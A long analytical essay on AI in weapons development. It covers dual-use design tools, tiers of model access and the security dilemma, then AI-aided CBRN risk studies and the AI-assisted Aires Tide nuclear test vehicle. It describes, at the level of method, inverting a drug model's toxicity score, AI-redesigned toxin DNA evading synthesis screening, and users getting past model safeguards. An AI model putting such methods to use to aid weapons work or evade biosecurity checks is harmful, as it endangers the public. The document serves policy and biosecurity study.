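# AI-Enabled Weapons Development: Dual-Use Risk, Controlled Access and Arms Races

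## What dual use means in weapons development, and the ways access can be limited

AI-enabled weapons development is the use of artificial intelligence in the research, design, testing and manufacture of weapons. It differs from autonomous weapons, in which software steers or fires the weapon, because the weapons it produces may contain no AI at all. The subject has become more urgent with frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model good enough to help a chemist or an aircraft engineer can also help those who work on weapons. Governments therefore have reasons to use the strongest models first, to keep them from others and to keep the results secret. People disagree about how much such a policy gains, and about whether it causes the arms race it is meant to win.

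A technology, model or finding is dual-use when it serves both peaceful and harmful or military ends. One example is the manufacturing system of Divergent Technologies, a company near Los Angeles, whose software designs metal structures and whose machines print and assemble the parts. In 2024 the company agreed to design and print chassis and suspension components for a Bugatti sports car, according to Digital Engineering 24/7's *Divergent, Bugatti Partner for Design and Manufacturing of Tourbillon Structures* (2024). A year later Divergent (2025) described using its design tools on the fuselage of a cruise missile for another firm, CoAspire. The team optimised the structure for fuel capacity and delivered the first hardware in week ten, and the missile completed a successful flight test. Axios' *America's arsenal of tomorrow* (2026) describes a single printing bay that can switch immediately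 from missile airframes to suspension parts. The finished missiles cost $200,000 to $500,000 each, compared with $2 million to $6 million for older standard types, though the cheaper missiles may not do everything the expensive ones do.

A design tool that trades weight against strength works the same way for a car part as for a missile part. A government cannot remove the tool's military use and keep its civilian one, so any controls must apply to who has the tool, to the materials or to the finished product. Bajema and Zarka (2025) expect the overlap between civilian and military uses to be greatest in chemistry and biology and much smaller in nuclear work. Their study of AI and weapons of mass destruction, *Revolution or Evolution?*, was funded by a US defence agency.

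### The stages of a weapons programme

Weapons development usually begins with a requirement, a statement of what the weapon must do, such as how far it must fly and what it must hit. AI can sift intelligence about a rival's equipment and suggest ways to counter it. A strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the US Department of Defense, sets up a project called Open Arsenal for "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". But officials still have to agree on the requirement, and they often ask for too much. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), an audit for Congress, lists overly prescriptive requirements among the persistent causes of delay. Traditionally, officials fix all the requirements at the start, before anyone has shown that engineers can meet them.

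In the next stage, design and simulation, AI can do much of the work itself. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, uses weather forecasting as a stand-in for the physics simulations behind modern weapons. One AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than traditional methods. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, that gain would take between 15 and 16 doublings, so hardware alone would not have delivered it until about 2045. The analogy is imperfect because weather models learn from decades of daily observations, whereas data on weapons are scarce or secret. Bajema and Zarka regard that scarcity as a main limit on what AI can do in this field.

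The Los Alamos paper also makes an argument about cost, which applies wherever checking an answer is cheap. If six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, take a year to come up with one promising new way to factor large numbers (and so to break codes), that one idea costs roughly a million dollars. By the paper's estimate, AI agents can generate and test a thousand candidate methods in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. These figures are illustrative, and most of the thousand may be worthless, but at that price a state can afford to test many methods that are each very unlikely to work.

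From the prototype onwards, physical work limits how fast a weapon can be developed. Prototypes can now be built quickly. The start-up Mach Industries says that it took an uncrewed aircraft from sketch to first flight in 71 days, though Reim notes in *Divergent Eyes 3D Printing And Robotic Assembly Of Up To 10,000 Units* that the firm did not explain this claim. An aircraft that has flown once still needs much more work before soldiers can rely on it as a weapon. Physical tests reveal faults that the simulation missed. Production needs factories, suppliers, materials and tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. No AI model can produce weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, as Bajema and Zarka point out. Certification, the formal finding that the weapon is safe and does what it should, depends on evidence from the physical tests, even if AI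 helps to sort the data and draft the documents. Fielding then supplies the weapon to trained units.

GAO found that the costliest American weapons programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, up from the previous year. The Pentagon has a faster route, meant to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with technologies that were not ready. AI that helped those technologies mature would remove a cause of delay. AI that only sped up design might leave more designs waiting for the later stages, and it could shorten a programme by no more than the time spent on design.

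Cyber weapons are an exception because they are software, so nearly all stages of their development take place on computers. Some factories are also moving more of their work into software. Divergent, for example, generates its manufacturing instructions directly from the digital design.

Slow stages also create a danger, which Generous and colleagues describe: the pace of defence programmes can fall out of step with the pace of science. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and the class is to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. If a rival used AI to find a way round such a system, the owner could not alter the system in time. AI may therefore make existing weapons obsolete sooner than it makes new ones available.

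### Faster states and stronger small groups

Apart from the risk that states get new weapons sooner, there is a risk that a small group might get a weapon that only a state could once make. Both risks depend on uplift, which is how much more a person or team can do with an AI model than without it. Bajema and Zarka use the word only for novices and speak of "raising the ceiling" when AI extends what already skilled people can do.

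Their study used about 150 questions to survey specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and between 17 and 53 people in each field answered the core questions. The specialists broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it helps most where expertise, data and facilities already exist. Several interviewees said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers, and that violent groups tend to stay with methods they know. According to the study, though, the greatest uplift in biology is likely to go to both state programmes and trained scientists who lack knowledge of weapons.

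This is informed opinion, mostly from the United States and its allies, which the researchers relied on because there are few historical cases to study. It also dates from September 2025, and the researchers expect the barrier of tacit knowledge to fall if robots take over laboratory work or if models match human experts in every field. Generous and colleagues also see no sign yet that AI lets individuals or small groups threaten a nation's survival, but they are less reassured, warning that this may reflect only the current state of the technology.

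The usefulness of a limit on access depends largely on whether a group still lacks information or physical resources. A model's refusal to teach weapons development does some good when the group lacks know-how, but export controls and inspections matter more when it lacks fissile material or a working laboratory. Refusals by another developer's public model achieve very little against a state that trains its own models.

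### The steps of access

Controlled access means letting some users have a model, capability or dataset and refusing others. How strictly access can be limited depends largely on who has the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it, because anyone with a copy can use the model without permission.

| Step | Who can use the model | What stays closed, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights (an open-weight model) | Anyone with suitable computers | Nothing in the model; its developer cannot withdraw the copies |
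| Public service with refusals | Anyone with an account | The weights, to all outsiders; dangerous answers, to all users, as long as the refusals hold |
| Vetted users | Trusted partners, meaning organisations that have passed a check | The model, to the public and to every firm or state without approval |
| Government preview before release | Officials first, the public later | The model, to everyone else until the preview ends |
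| Classified computers with secret outputs | Cleared staff of one government | The questions and results, to the public and to rivals, and possibly to the developer too |
| Secret model | A small circle inside a government or company | The fact that the model exists, to rivals, the public and most legislators |

Exclusive access, the strictest form, means that only one government may use a model or see what it produces. Both of the last two rows can amount to exclusive access. Even when anyone can buy a model, a government that runs it on closed machines and classifies the answers has exclusive access to those answers.

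The same model can be available at several levels of access at once. DefenseMirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy* describes the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service, which gives suitably cleared personnel access to models from US companies such as Google and xAI. Both companies also serve the public, so the restriction applies to the service and whatever passes through it, while the underlying technology is on general sale.

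People can get around the more open forms of restricted access. Generous and colleagues call the guardrails on models "notoriously brittle" and note that open models are not far behind industry's, and that the United States cannot control what foreign developers release. They conclude that denying people the insights available from AI "seems impossible at the moment". On that view, a restriction delays access, and its value depends on what defenders do before a comparable model becomes available for download.

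The closed steps have a different weakness. By hiding a government's progress from its rivals, they also hide whatever might have reassured them. Generous and colleagues argue that the absence of a published breakthrough in other countries should not reassure anyone, because a state that had one would keep it secret. A foreign analyst can reason the same way about the United States.

### The security dilemma

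*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of what follows from such suspicion. It describes a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. One example is Britain before the First World War, which needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy of that size could also raid any coast, cut off any country's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them, and Jervis thinks they were right. But they overlooked what the Germans knew well, that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

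Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. A line of forts with a small garrison, for example, threatens hardly anybody. When attack has the advantage and the two postures look alike, even states that want only to keep what they have will arm like aggressors. Much of this arming comes from the fear of being the state that held back, and that fear grows with the stakes. The stakes would be highest if a rival could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower other states despite their nuclear deterrents.

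Nuclear-armed rivals deter attack by being able to strike back. A missile shield over one side's cities weakens the other side's threat of retaliation, so the other side may see the shield as preparation for a first strike. Russia and China make this complaint about Golden Dome, the missile-defence system that President Trump announced in May 2025. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, reports a joint statement that accuses Washington of seeking a first-strike capability. *Golden Dome for America*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains the reasoning that American missiles would destroy most of the opposing force and the shield would then stop the weakened retaliation. In May 2026, the two governments repeated the charge that the plans threaten strategic stability, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States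 over Golden Dome plans* (2026).

Public complaints are weak evidence of what leaders in Moscow and Beijing fear. Another CSIS analysis, *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, replies that both countries have been developing space weapons and will continue with or without the shield, and that any weapon can be used for attack as well as defence. The first point is fair, but the second does not help Washington much, because a declaration of defensive intent is not enough to reassure a rival if the same weapon could be used to attack.

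The intent behind research is even harder to judge than the intent behind hardware. Jervis observes that a state may study how to find enemy submarines only to learn whether its own are safe, yet the same study threatens the other side's deterrent. Generous and colleagues recommend similar research for AI. They want the national laboratories to search at large scale for threats that AI could create, arguing that nobody can know what a rival might find without trying it. Even if the motive is sincere, an outsider would see a weapons laboratory using AI to look for new weapons. The Pentagon says on AI.mil that its simulation project, Ender's Foundry, is meant to "stay ahead of AI-enabled adversaries", and those adversaries will probably want to stay ahead too.

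Jervis also saw some hope in the fact that an aggressor must build offensive weapons before it can use them. Building them almost always takes time and is hard to hide, so peaceful states get a warning and can keep fewer arms in the meantime. AI could shorten that warning by speeding up design, and keeping its outputs secret could remove part of it. A rival would then have to arm against what it imagines the classified computers have produced.

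## A drug-discovery model asked for toxic molecules, and what followed in biology

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases, and its scientists had never considered the question, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, prepared for the talk by testing how their own software could be misused. They presented the results in 2021, published them with two co-authors in 2022 and briefed the White House science office. The experiment, which took place entirely on a computer, has become a standard example of how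 AI could help invent weapons.

### A reversed score

Drug-discovery software of this kind proposes new molecules, scores each one on its likely effectiveness and toxicity, and uses the scores to guide its next proposals. The company normally penalised toxicity, but for the experiment Urbina and colleagues rewarded it. The run took less than six hours on a 2015 Mac and produced some 40,000 candidates, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

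The list included known chemical weapons that were absent from the training data, which suggests that the search was moving toward toxic molecules. Many other candidates were new, and the software predicted that some would be more toxic than the known ones. But the new molecules were chemically unlike the pesticides, pollutants and drugs from which the model had learned about toxicity, and predictions are least reliable for molecules so different from the training data. The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules. They were already uneasy about what they had done, so they did not even narrow down the list by computer. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, therefore treats the experiment as proof of how easily someone can reverse the aim of such a model, not as proof that any of the molecules is toxic.

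To turn a molecule on the list into a weapon, chemists would have to find a way to make it, check that it is as toxic as predicted, produce it in quantity, keep it stable and find a means of delivery. The Los Alamos argument about ideas that take little effort does not apply here, because every check takes laboratory work. The 40,000 unchecked candidates may be more of a burden than a help to anyone without a laboratory.

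Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory was impossible in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that such a quick supply of candidates could still speed up the work. Both may be right about different users, since a state programme with chemists and test facilities could work through a list that a small group could not use.

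A small group would also have little reason to want a new agent. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) points out that chemists already know how to make the older agents, which are therefore easier to produce than anything new. The conference's organisers wrote that paper, and one of them also co-wrote the paper on the experiment. A new compound would not get round the law either, because the Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical used as a weapon. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) goes further and calls the whole fear unreasonable, since the world already has enough chemical weapons.

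The experimenters still wanted limits on access. They proposed that developers offer such models through an online interface instead of releasing the code, check users' credentials before admitting them and cap the number of molecules each user can generate. This would move drug-discovery models from open download to vetted users. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought such rules premature until someone had shown that the technology could readily lead to a weapon. The limits would also make the models somewhat less convenient for legitimate researchers.

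### Repairing the screening of DNA orders

Biology has a point of control that chemistry largely lacks. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which use software to compare each order with the genes of known toxins and dangerous microbes. The 2022 paper criticized how few comparable checks exist for companies that make chemicals to order.

AI can now redesign a protein so that its genetic code looks unfamiliar but the protein may still work. In 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI safety in protein design, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, worked with Bruce Wittmann, also of Microsoft, and the biochemist David Baker to write altered codes for a known toxin using AI. They sent the codes to four DNA companies, and virtually all passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the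 US National Security Council, came to the workshop and advised the team not to distribute its paper.

The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal *Science* two years later. The team used AI to generate codes for more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and ran them through the companies' screening software. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the software caught the variants inconsistently and missed thousands. The team then worked with the software's makers to update the databases of threats and adjust how the programs compare sequences. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

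The remaining 3% is a share of the variants rated most dangerous, so it can't be used to work out how many of the full 75,000 still get through. Nobody knows how many of the variants would do harm, because the team designed them on a computer and did not make the proteins. The danger ratings were themselves predictions, as they were for the toxic molecules.

The repair may also need repeating, because it improves recognition of disguised versions of known threats, while a protein designed from scratch may resemble nothing in the databases. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting such future threats a significant challenge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also lists evading DNA screening among the tasks on which AI agents have outperformed the median human expert.

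Wittmann and colleagues published their main findings so that other screening providers would learn of the problem, but withheld the sensitive data and code because these would have shown readers which variants screening still missed. They gave the withheld material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, which sorts it into tiers by hazard. Applicants must state who they are, where they work and what they want the data for, and biosecurity experts review each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The arrangement also provides for releasing material once the danger has passed, and for another trusted body to take over if the organisation closes.

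This is controlled access to a finding, and it seems to have worked reasonably well. The screening companies, acting as trusted partners, learned of the weakness while it was still secret and used the time to fix it. AI companies have since given defenders similar early access to models that find flaws in software. The two-year delay was useful because a defence could be built and the few people who had to build it were easy to identify.

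This arrangement relies on the reviewers' judgement, and independent scientists cannot check the withheld results without permission. Secrecy also gives only partial protection, because a skilled team with similar design tools could produce its own variants. Locking the files mainly keeps the finding from people who could use a ready-made list but could not generate one.

### Novices in the laboratory

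The DNA study did not establish whether an untrained person could use a dangerous design. AI already appears to match experts on written tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites one about problems in virology laboratories, on which the best model scored 43.8% and virologists scored 22.1% in their own specialities. Researchers had to put beginners in a laboratory to find out whether this ability helps them work with real equipment.

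The first trials were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares past trials, including two laboratory studies from 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. In one study, the AI company Anthropic tested its model Claude with eight people and found no evidence of uplift. In the other, a different team randomly assigned ten people to two groups of five and saw a trend in favour of AI that was too weak to support a conclusion.

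Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, then ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, it gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience tasks that together model the production of a virus, using harmless materials. Of these people, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

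Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the others succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 (a lower success rate with AI) to 2.6.

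Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish, so they overestimated both the novices and the models. The trial is good evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a modest one.

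Results on computer-based tasks were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices using models of the same generation gave answers 4.16 times as accurate as those of people who had only the internet. They also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score for comparison. The models alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

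Almost 90% of the participants in that study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. By this measure, the refusals of publicly available AI services worked poorly, at least in 2025.

No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models has yet appeared. The AI company Reflection gave novices five hours to write a plan using either a pre-launch version of its model Beam or an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it was too small for statistical significance, one unusual participant distorted the results, and no group worked without a model. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

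### How strong a barrier is hands-on skill?

One explanation for the gap between results on paper and in the laboratory is tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to hold the instruments. If the main obstacle is this kind of practical skill, better chatbot answers will not remove it.

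McKelvey, the official who had advised Microsoft's team, has since argued the opposite for RAND, an American research institute. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge and create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out the complex chemistry needed for a bomb, and argue that most of what such a project needs can be put into words. In long conversations, three models from 2024 gave them what they judged to be accurate guidance for a difficult laboratory procedure.

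However, nobody followed that guidance in a lab, and the questions came from two experts rather than a beginner. Hong and colleagues came closer to a real test, with newer models, and nearly all their novices failed. Yet one of their results supports the RAND argument. They had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on trained manual skill and visual judgment, but more than half of the people without AI succeeded.

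In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, explain this by separating skills that people usually treat as one. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The sceptics mainly dispute this last claim. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that past weapons projects have failed even when trained people ran them, which suggests that some of the harder skills are necessary too.

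Some of the failures in the Active Site trial were unrelated to manual skill. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with choosing starting materials from a supplied list, a step that needs only a computer. The trial's original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12, or about 21%, went on to succeed. The later analysis found that only 29 had used a combination and an approach that could work, and the success rate among those 29 was 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

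This weakens the case for tacit knowledge as the main barrier but does not rule it out. The people who chose correctly may also have been the most capable, in which case the others would have done worse than 41% even with good advice. And 17 of the 29 who had a workable plan still failed. The results suggest that both bad advice and lack of hands-on practice held participants back, and that better models are removing the first obstacle.

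The trial was also easier in some ways than a real project, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain any materials and never had to combine the separate tasks. But they were beginners, who may be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that someone with a university course in biology can ask sharper questions and notice a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit of AI, but they could check this only on the cell-growing task and among people who all had very little experience.

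A large uplift in skill would raise the danger by a smaller factor, because most people who could do harm do not want to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This estimate is a matter of opinion, but a doubling would be serious enough to justify precautions.

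### Blocking small groups and excluding states

These results moderately support keeping some capabilities from individuals and small groups. They depend on what others supply, so a refusal can stop them at several points. Screening DNA orders is valuable because chatbot refusals often fail, and screening works whichever model the customer has used. Some AI companies are also slowing public access to AI agents that can operate specialised biological software, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) from NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. That seems sensible while nobody has tested such agents with novices in a laboratory.

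A state that trains its own models can also make its own DNA, so these measures do little to stop it. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which likewise argues that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments must rely mostly on deterrence against a state programme. None of the trials tested whether withholding a model slows a state down.

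The two kinds of restriction also affect other governments differently. When DNA companies repair their screening, terrorists everywhere find it harder to order dangerous DNA, and no government becomes less safe. Rival states can support such measures for the same reason they have supported nonproliferation. But if a government keeps a model for itself, it shuts out its rivals along with terrorists, and the rivals may reasonably ask what it is using the model for.

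## Aires Tide: a commercial AI model at the US nuclear weapons laboratories

The three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have most of what the novices in the biology trials lacked. They employ trained weapons designers and have supercomputers, test facilities and decades of classified data. If AI mainly helps experts, as the specialists surveyed by Bajema and Zarka broadly believe, its effects should appear early in places like these.

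In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, announced Aires Tide, a cone-shaped test vehicle 11 feet (3.4 metres) tall. Engineers designed it with the help of a commercial AI model and 3D-printed it in metal. Its sensors are meant to record the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target.

### How the models reached the laboratories

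Los Alamos built Venado, a supercomputer suited to AI, in 2024 and first used it for research on topics such as new materials and disease. In 2025 the laboratory moved the machine to a classified network, and by August it was running OpenAI's latest reasoning models there, according to NNSA (2025). All three weapons laboratories share Venado. The agency said that researchers would study how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats, and it did not mention designing new weapons.

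Bob Webster, who runs the weapons programme at Los Alamos, told an industry conference in January 2026 that the laboratory wanted to ask the AI questions that nobody should ask in the open, "because it might actually get the answer right" (Wilden, *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform As Key*). The laboratories thus have exclusive access to these answers, although OpenAI also sells the models to the public.

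On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, experiments and data with AI. Most public descriptions emphasise scientific discovery. But seven of the 26 challenges the department set for it concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Some are protective, such as detecting a nuclear attack or tracing radioactive material to its source. Others would use AI to search the records of old weapons tests and speed the handover of designs to the factories. A June 2026 memorandum on military AI also instructed officials to use Genesis for national security.

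Aires Tide shows what the laboratories could do with AI, but it is weak evidence of what the new Genesis programme has added. NNSA (2026) calls the project the first tangible demonstration of Genesis, but the engineers started work in October 2025, before Trump signed the Genesis order, and Venado was already running OpenAI's models by then.

### People set the aims and AI runs the search

Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, described the method in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. His team connected an AI model to the software that simulates heat and stress. If an engineer wanted a structure that holds the payload in a certain place without heating up too much in flight, the AI would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options. Engineers used to set up each simulation by hand, which Turner said could take 99% of their time.

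The AI tools worked on the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including the position of the sensors, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*. The label "AI-designed" therefore seems to apply mainly to the inside of the cone. SIGNAL Media calls the model "OpenAI Version 3", probably meaning o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released publicly in 2025.

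Scientists at the three laboratories have published more detail about MADA, a similar system they built to study fusion energy. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version, and *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one. MADA consists of several AI agents, which are language models that can operate other software.

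The user first states in ordinary language what to improve, which features may change and within what limits. One agent prepares the shape for simulation and another proposes a first batch of designs. A third sends the batch to the supercomputer and collects the results. The second agent then ranks the designs and proposes a new batch, usually close to the best designs so far. This cycle repeats until the user ends it or the designs stop improving.

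In one trial, MADA compared 40 designs in about 40 minutes. Menon and colleagues estimate that a comparable study typically takes days, though they did not have a human team repeat the trial. The agents saved time on tasks such as writing scripts, monitoring jobs and reading the output. Each simulation still took about 20 minutes, as usual.

AI can also reduce the number of simulations needed. In *URSA*, Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues (2025) tested a Los Alamos system of agents on another fusion problem. The system found a nearly optimal design in fewer than ten simulations, while a standard statistical search needed at least 47 to match it. The researchers suspect that the language model's reasoning directed the search towards promising designs.

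All these results come from simulations, and the agents still need supervision. On one of MADA's test problems, the agents repeatedly chose a good design but missed the best one. When the researchers first let agents work entirely alone, the agents wasted computing time on badly conceived runs. The team then required an expert's approval before each major step, and concluded that "bounded autonomy" is more useful than full autonomy.

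Los Alamos has publicly released URSA's code, so the United States cannot stay ahead by keeping the agents secret. The laboratories' advantage lies more in their tested simulation software, classified data and experienced staff, but rival nuclear states have their own.

### What "seven times faster" compares

NNSA says that Aires Tide was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". Sandia says that researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in the five months from October 2025 to March 2026, and that this would normally take about two years. Sandia's figures imply a smaller speed-up, of about 4.8 times.

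The larger figure may cover manufacturing alone, as NNSA's wording suggests, while Sandia's covers the whole project. Turner says the laboratories have data for such comparisons, but the announcements do not include them. They also do not specify what the cost figure covers, such as whether it includes staff and supercomputer time.

The five-month period ended before the flight tests. On 19 May 2026, the team dropped two vehicles from about 32,000 feet (roughly 10 kilometres) over an army test range in Utah. The time from October to the drop was about seven and a half months. If the usual two years include a flight test, the speed-up falls to a factor of about 3.2.

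The vehicles that flew were also smaller than the full-size version displayed on the National Mall in Washington, and the announcements do not mention any flight by the full-size version. Sandia describes the vehicle in the 19 May test as half-scale, and SIGNAL Media reports that the team flew two smaller versions from a balloon and recovered one. A balloon drop can show whether a vehicle is stable and how it vibrates, but it can't show whether the structure would survive a return from space, when a warhead gets far hotter.

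It is also impossible to say how much of the saving came from AI, because the team used 3D printing and some of the world's most powerful computers as well. The engineers printed the fuselage's seven nested pieces together in less than six days. Turner said that standard manufacturing "would take us forever". To measure AI's contribution, the laboratories would need a second team with the same printer and computers but no AI model. The difficulty Turner mentioned was getting the sites to communicate and share their design files.

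Aires Tide is a test vehicle, not a warhead. Sandia calls it a "concept demonstrator" and does not intend to put it into production. Nobody had to make plutonium parts for it or certify that it would still work after decades in storage. By comparison, warhead refurbishment programmes typically take a decade. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) expects the first production unit of the W80-4, a refurbished warhead for a new cruise missile, in September 2027.

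Still, cheaper test vehicles could help a real weapons programme. If engineers can build one in weeks, they can fly more often and find faults earlier.

### How far faster design shortens a programme

A simple formula shows how much a programme gains when AI speeds up only part of it. Suppose that a stage takes up a share *p* of the total time and AI makes that stage *s* times faster. The rest of the programme, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, and the faster stage now takes *p*/*s*. The whole programme therefore speeds up by a factor of

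1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If design takes 20% of the time and becomes 20 times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.8 + 0.01), or about 1.23. A ten-year programme would then take 8.1 years. If design took no time, the programme would still take eight years, so even a much better AI model could save only about five more weeks.

The 20% share is an assumption, and the 20-fold gain comes second-hand from the Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico disarmament organisation critical of the laboratories. Its 19 February press release, *U.S. nuclear warhead agency to "go fast" to fill "deterrence gaps"* (2026), says that Los Alamos and Livermore both reported a 20-fold increase in the speed of "warhead design computation". The group's director, Greg Mello, attended the January conference at which Webster spoke.

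The group's earlier notes on the conference, *Bulletin 373* (2026), are more cautious. They say Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer "will" speed up design calculations by more than 20 times, and that Los Alamos expected a comparable gain from combining AI with Venado.

The Livermore figure appears to describe the computer rather than AI. In SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization*, Brad Wallin, who manages the laboratory's weapons programme, says El Capitan is about 20 times faster than the previous machine. He adds that AI was not the reason for acquiring it and that work on AI techniques there is only beginning. The Los Alamos figure includes AI, but it comes from Mello's account of what the laboratory said.

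Running calculations 20 times faster speeds up the design stage by less than that, because designers also have to think, discuss and review. If computing takes up half of the design stage, the whole programme speeds up by a factor of about 1.1 and still lasts nine years. Agents like MADA could also shorten some of the human work, so a 20-fold gain for the entire stage is possible but optimistic.

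The result changes much more if AI or other improvements also speed up testing and production. The table assumes a ten-year programme, divided for illustration into two years of design, then three of testing, then five of production.

| What speeds up | Design (years) | Testing (years) | Production (years) | Total (years) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design, 20 times | 0.1 | 3 | 5 | 8.1 | 1.23 |
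| Design, 20 times; testing, twice | 0.1 | 1.5 | 5 | 6.6 | 1.52 |
| Testing and production, twice; design unchanged | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 1.67 |
| Design, 20 times; testing and production, twice | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.44 |

Doubling the speed of testing and production saves more than twice as much time as making design 20 times faster. Even with design 20 times faster, testing and production would both have to become about four times faster for the whole programme to match the 4.8-fold speed-up of Aires Tide.

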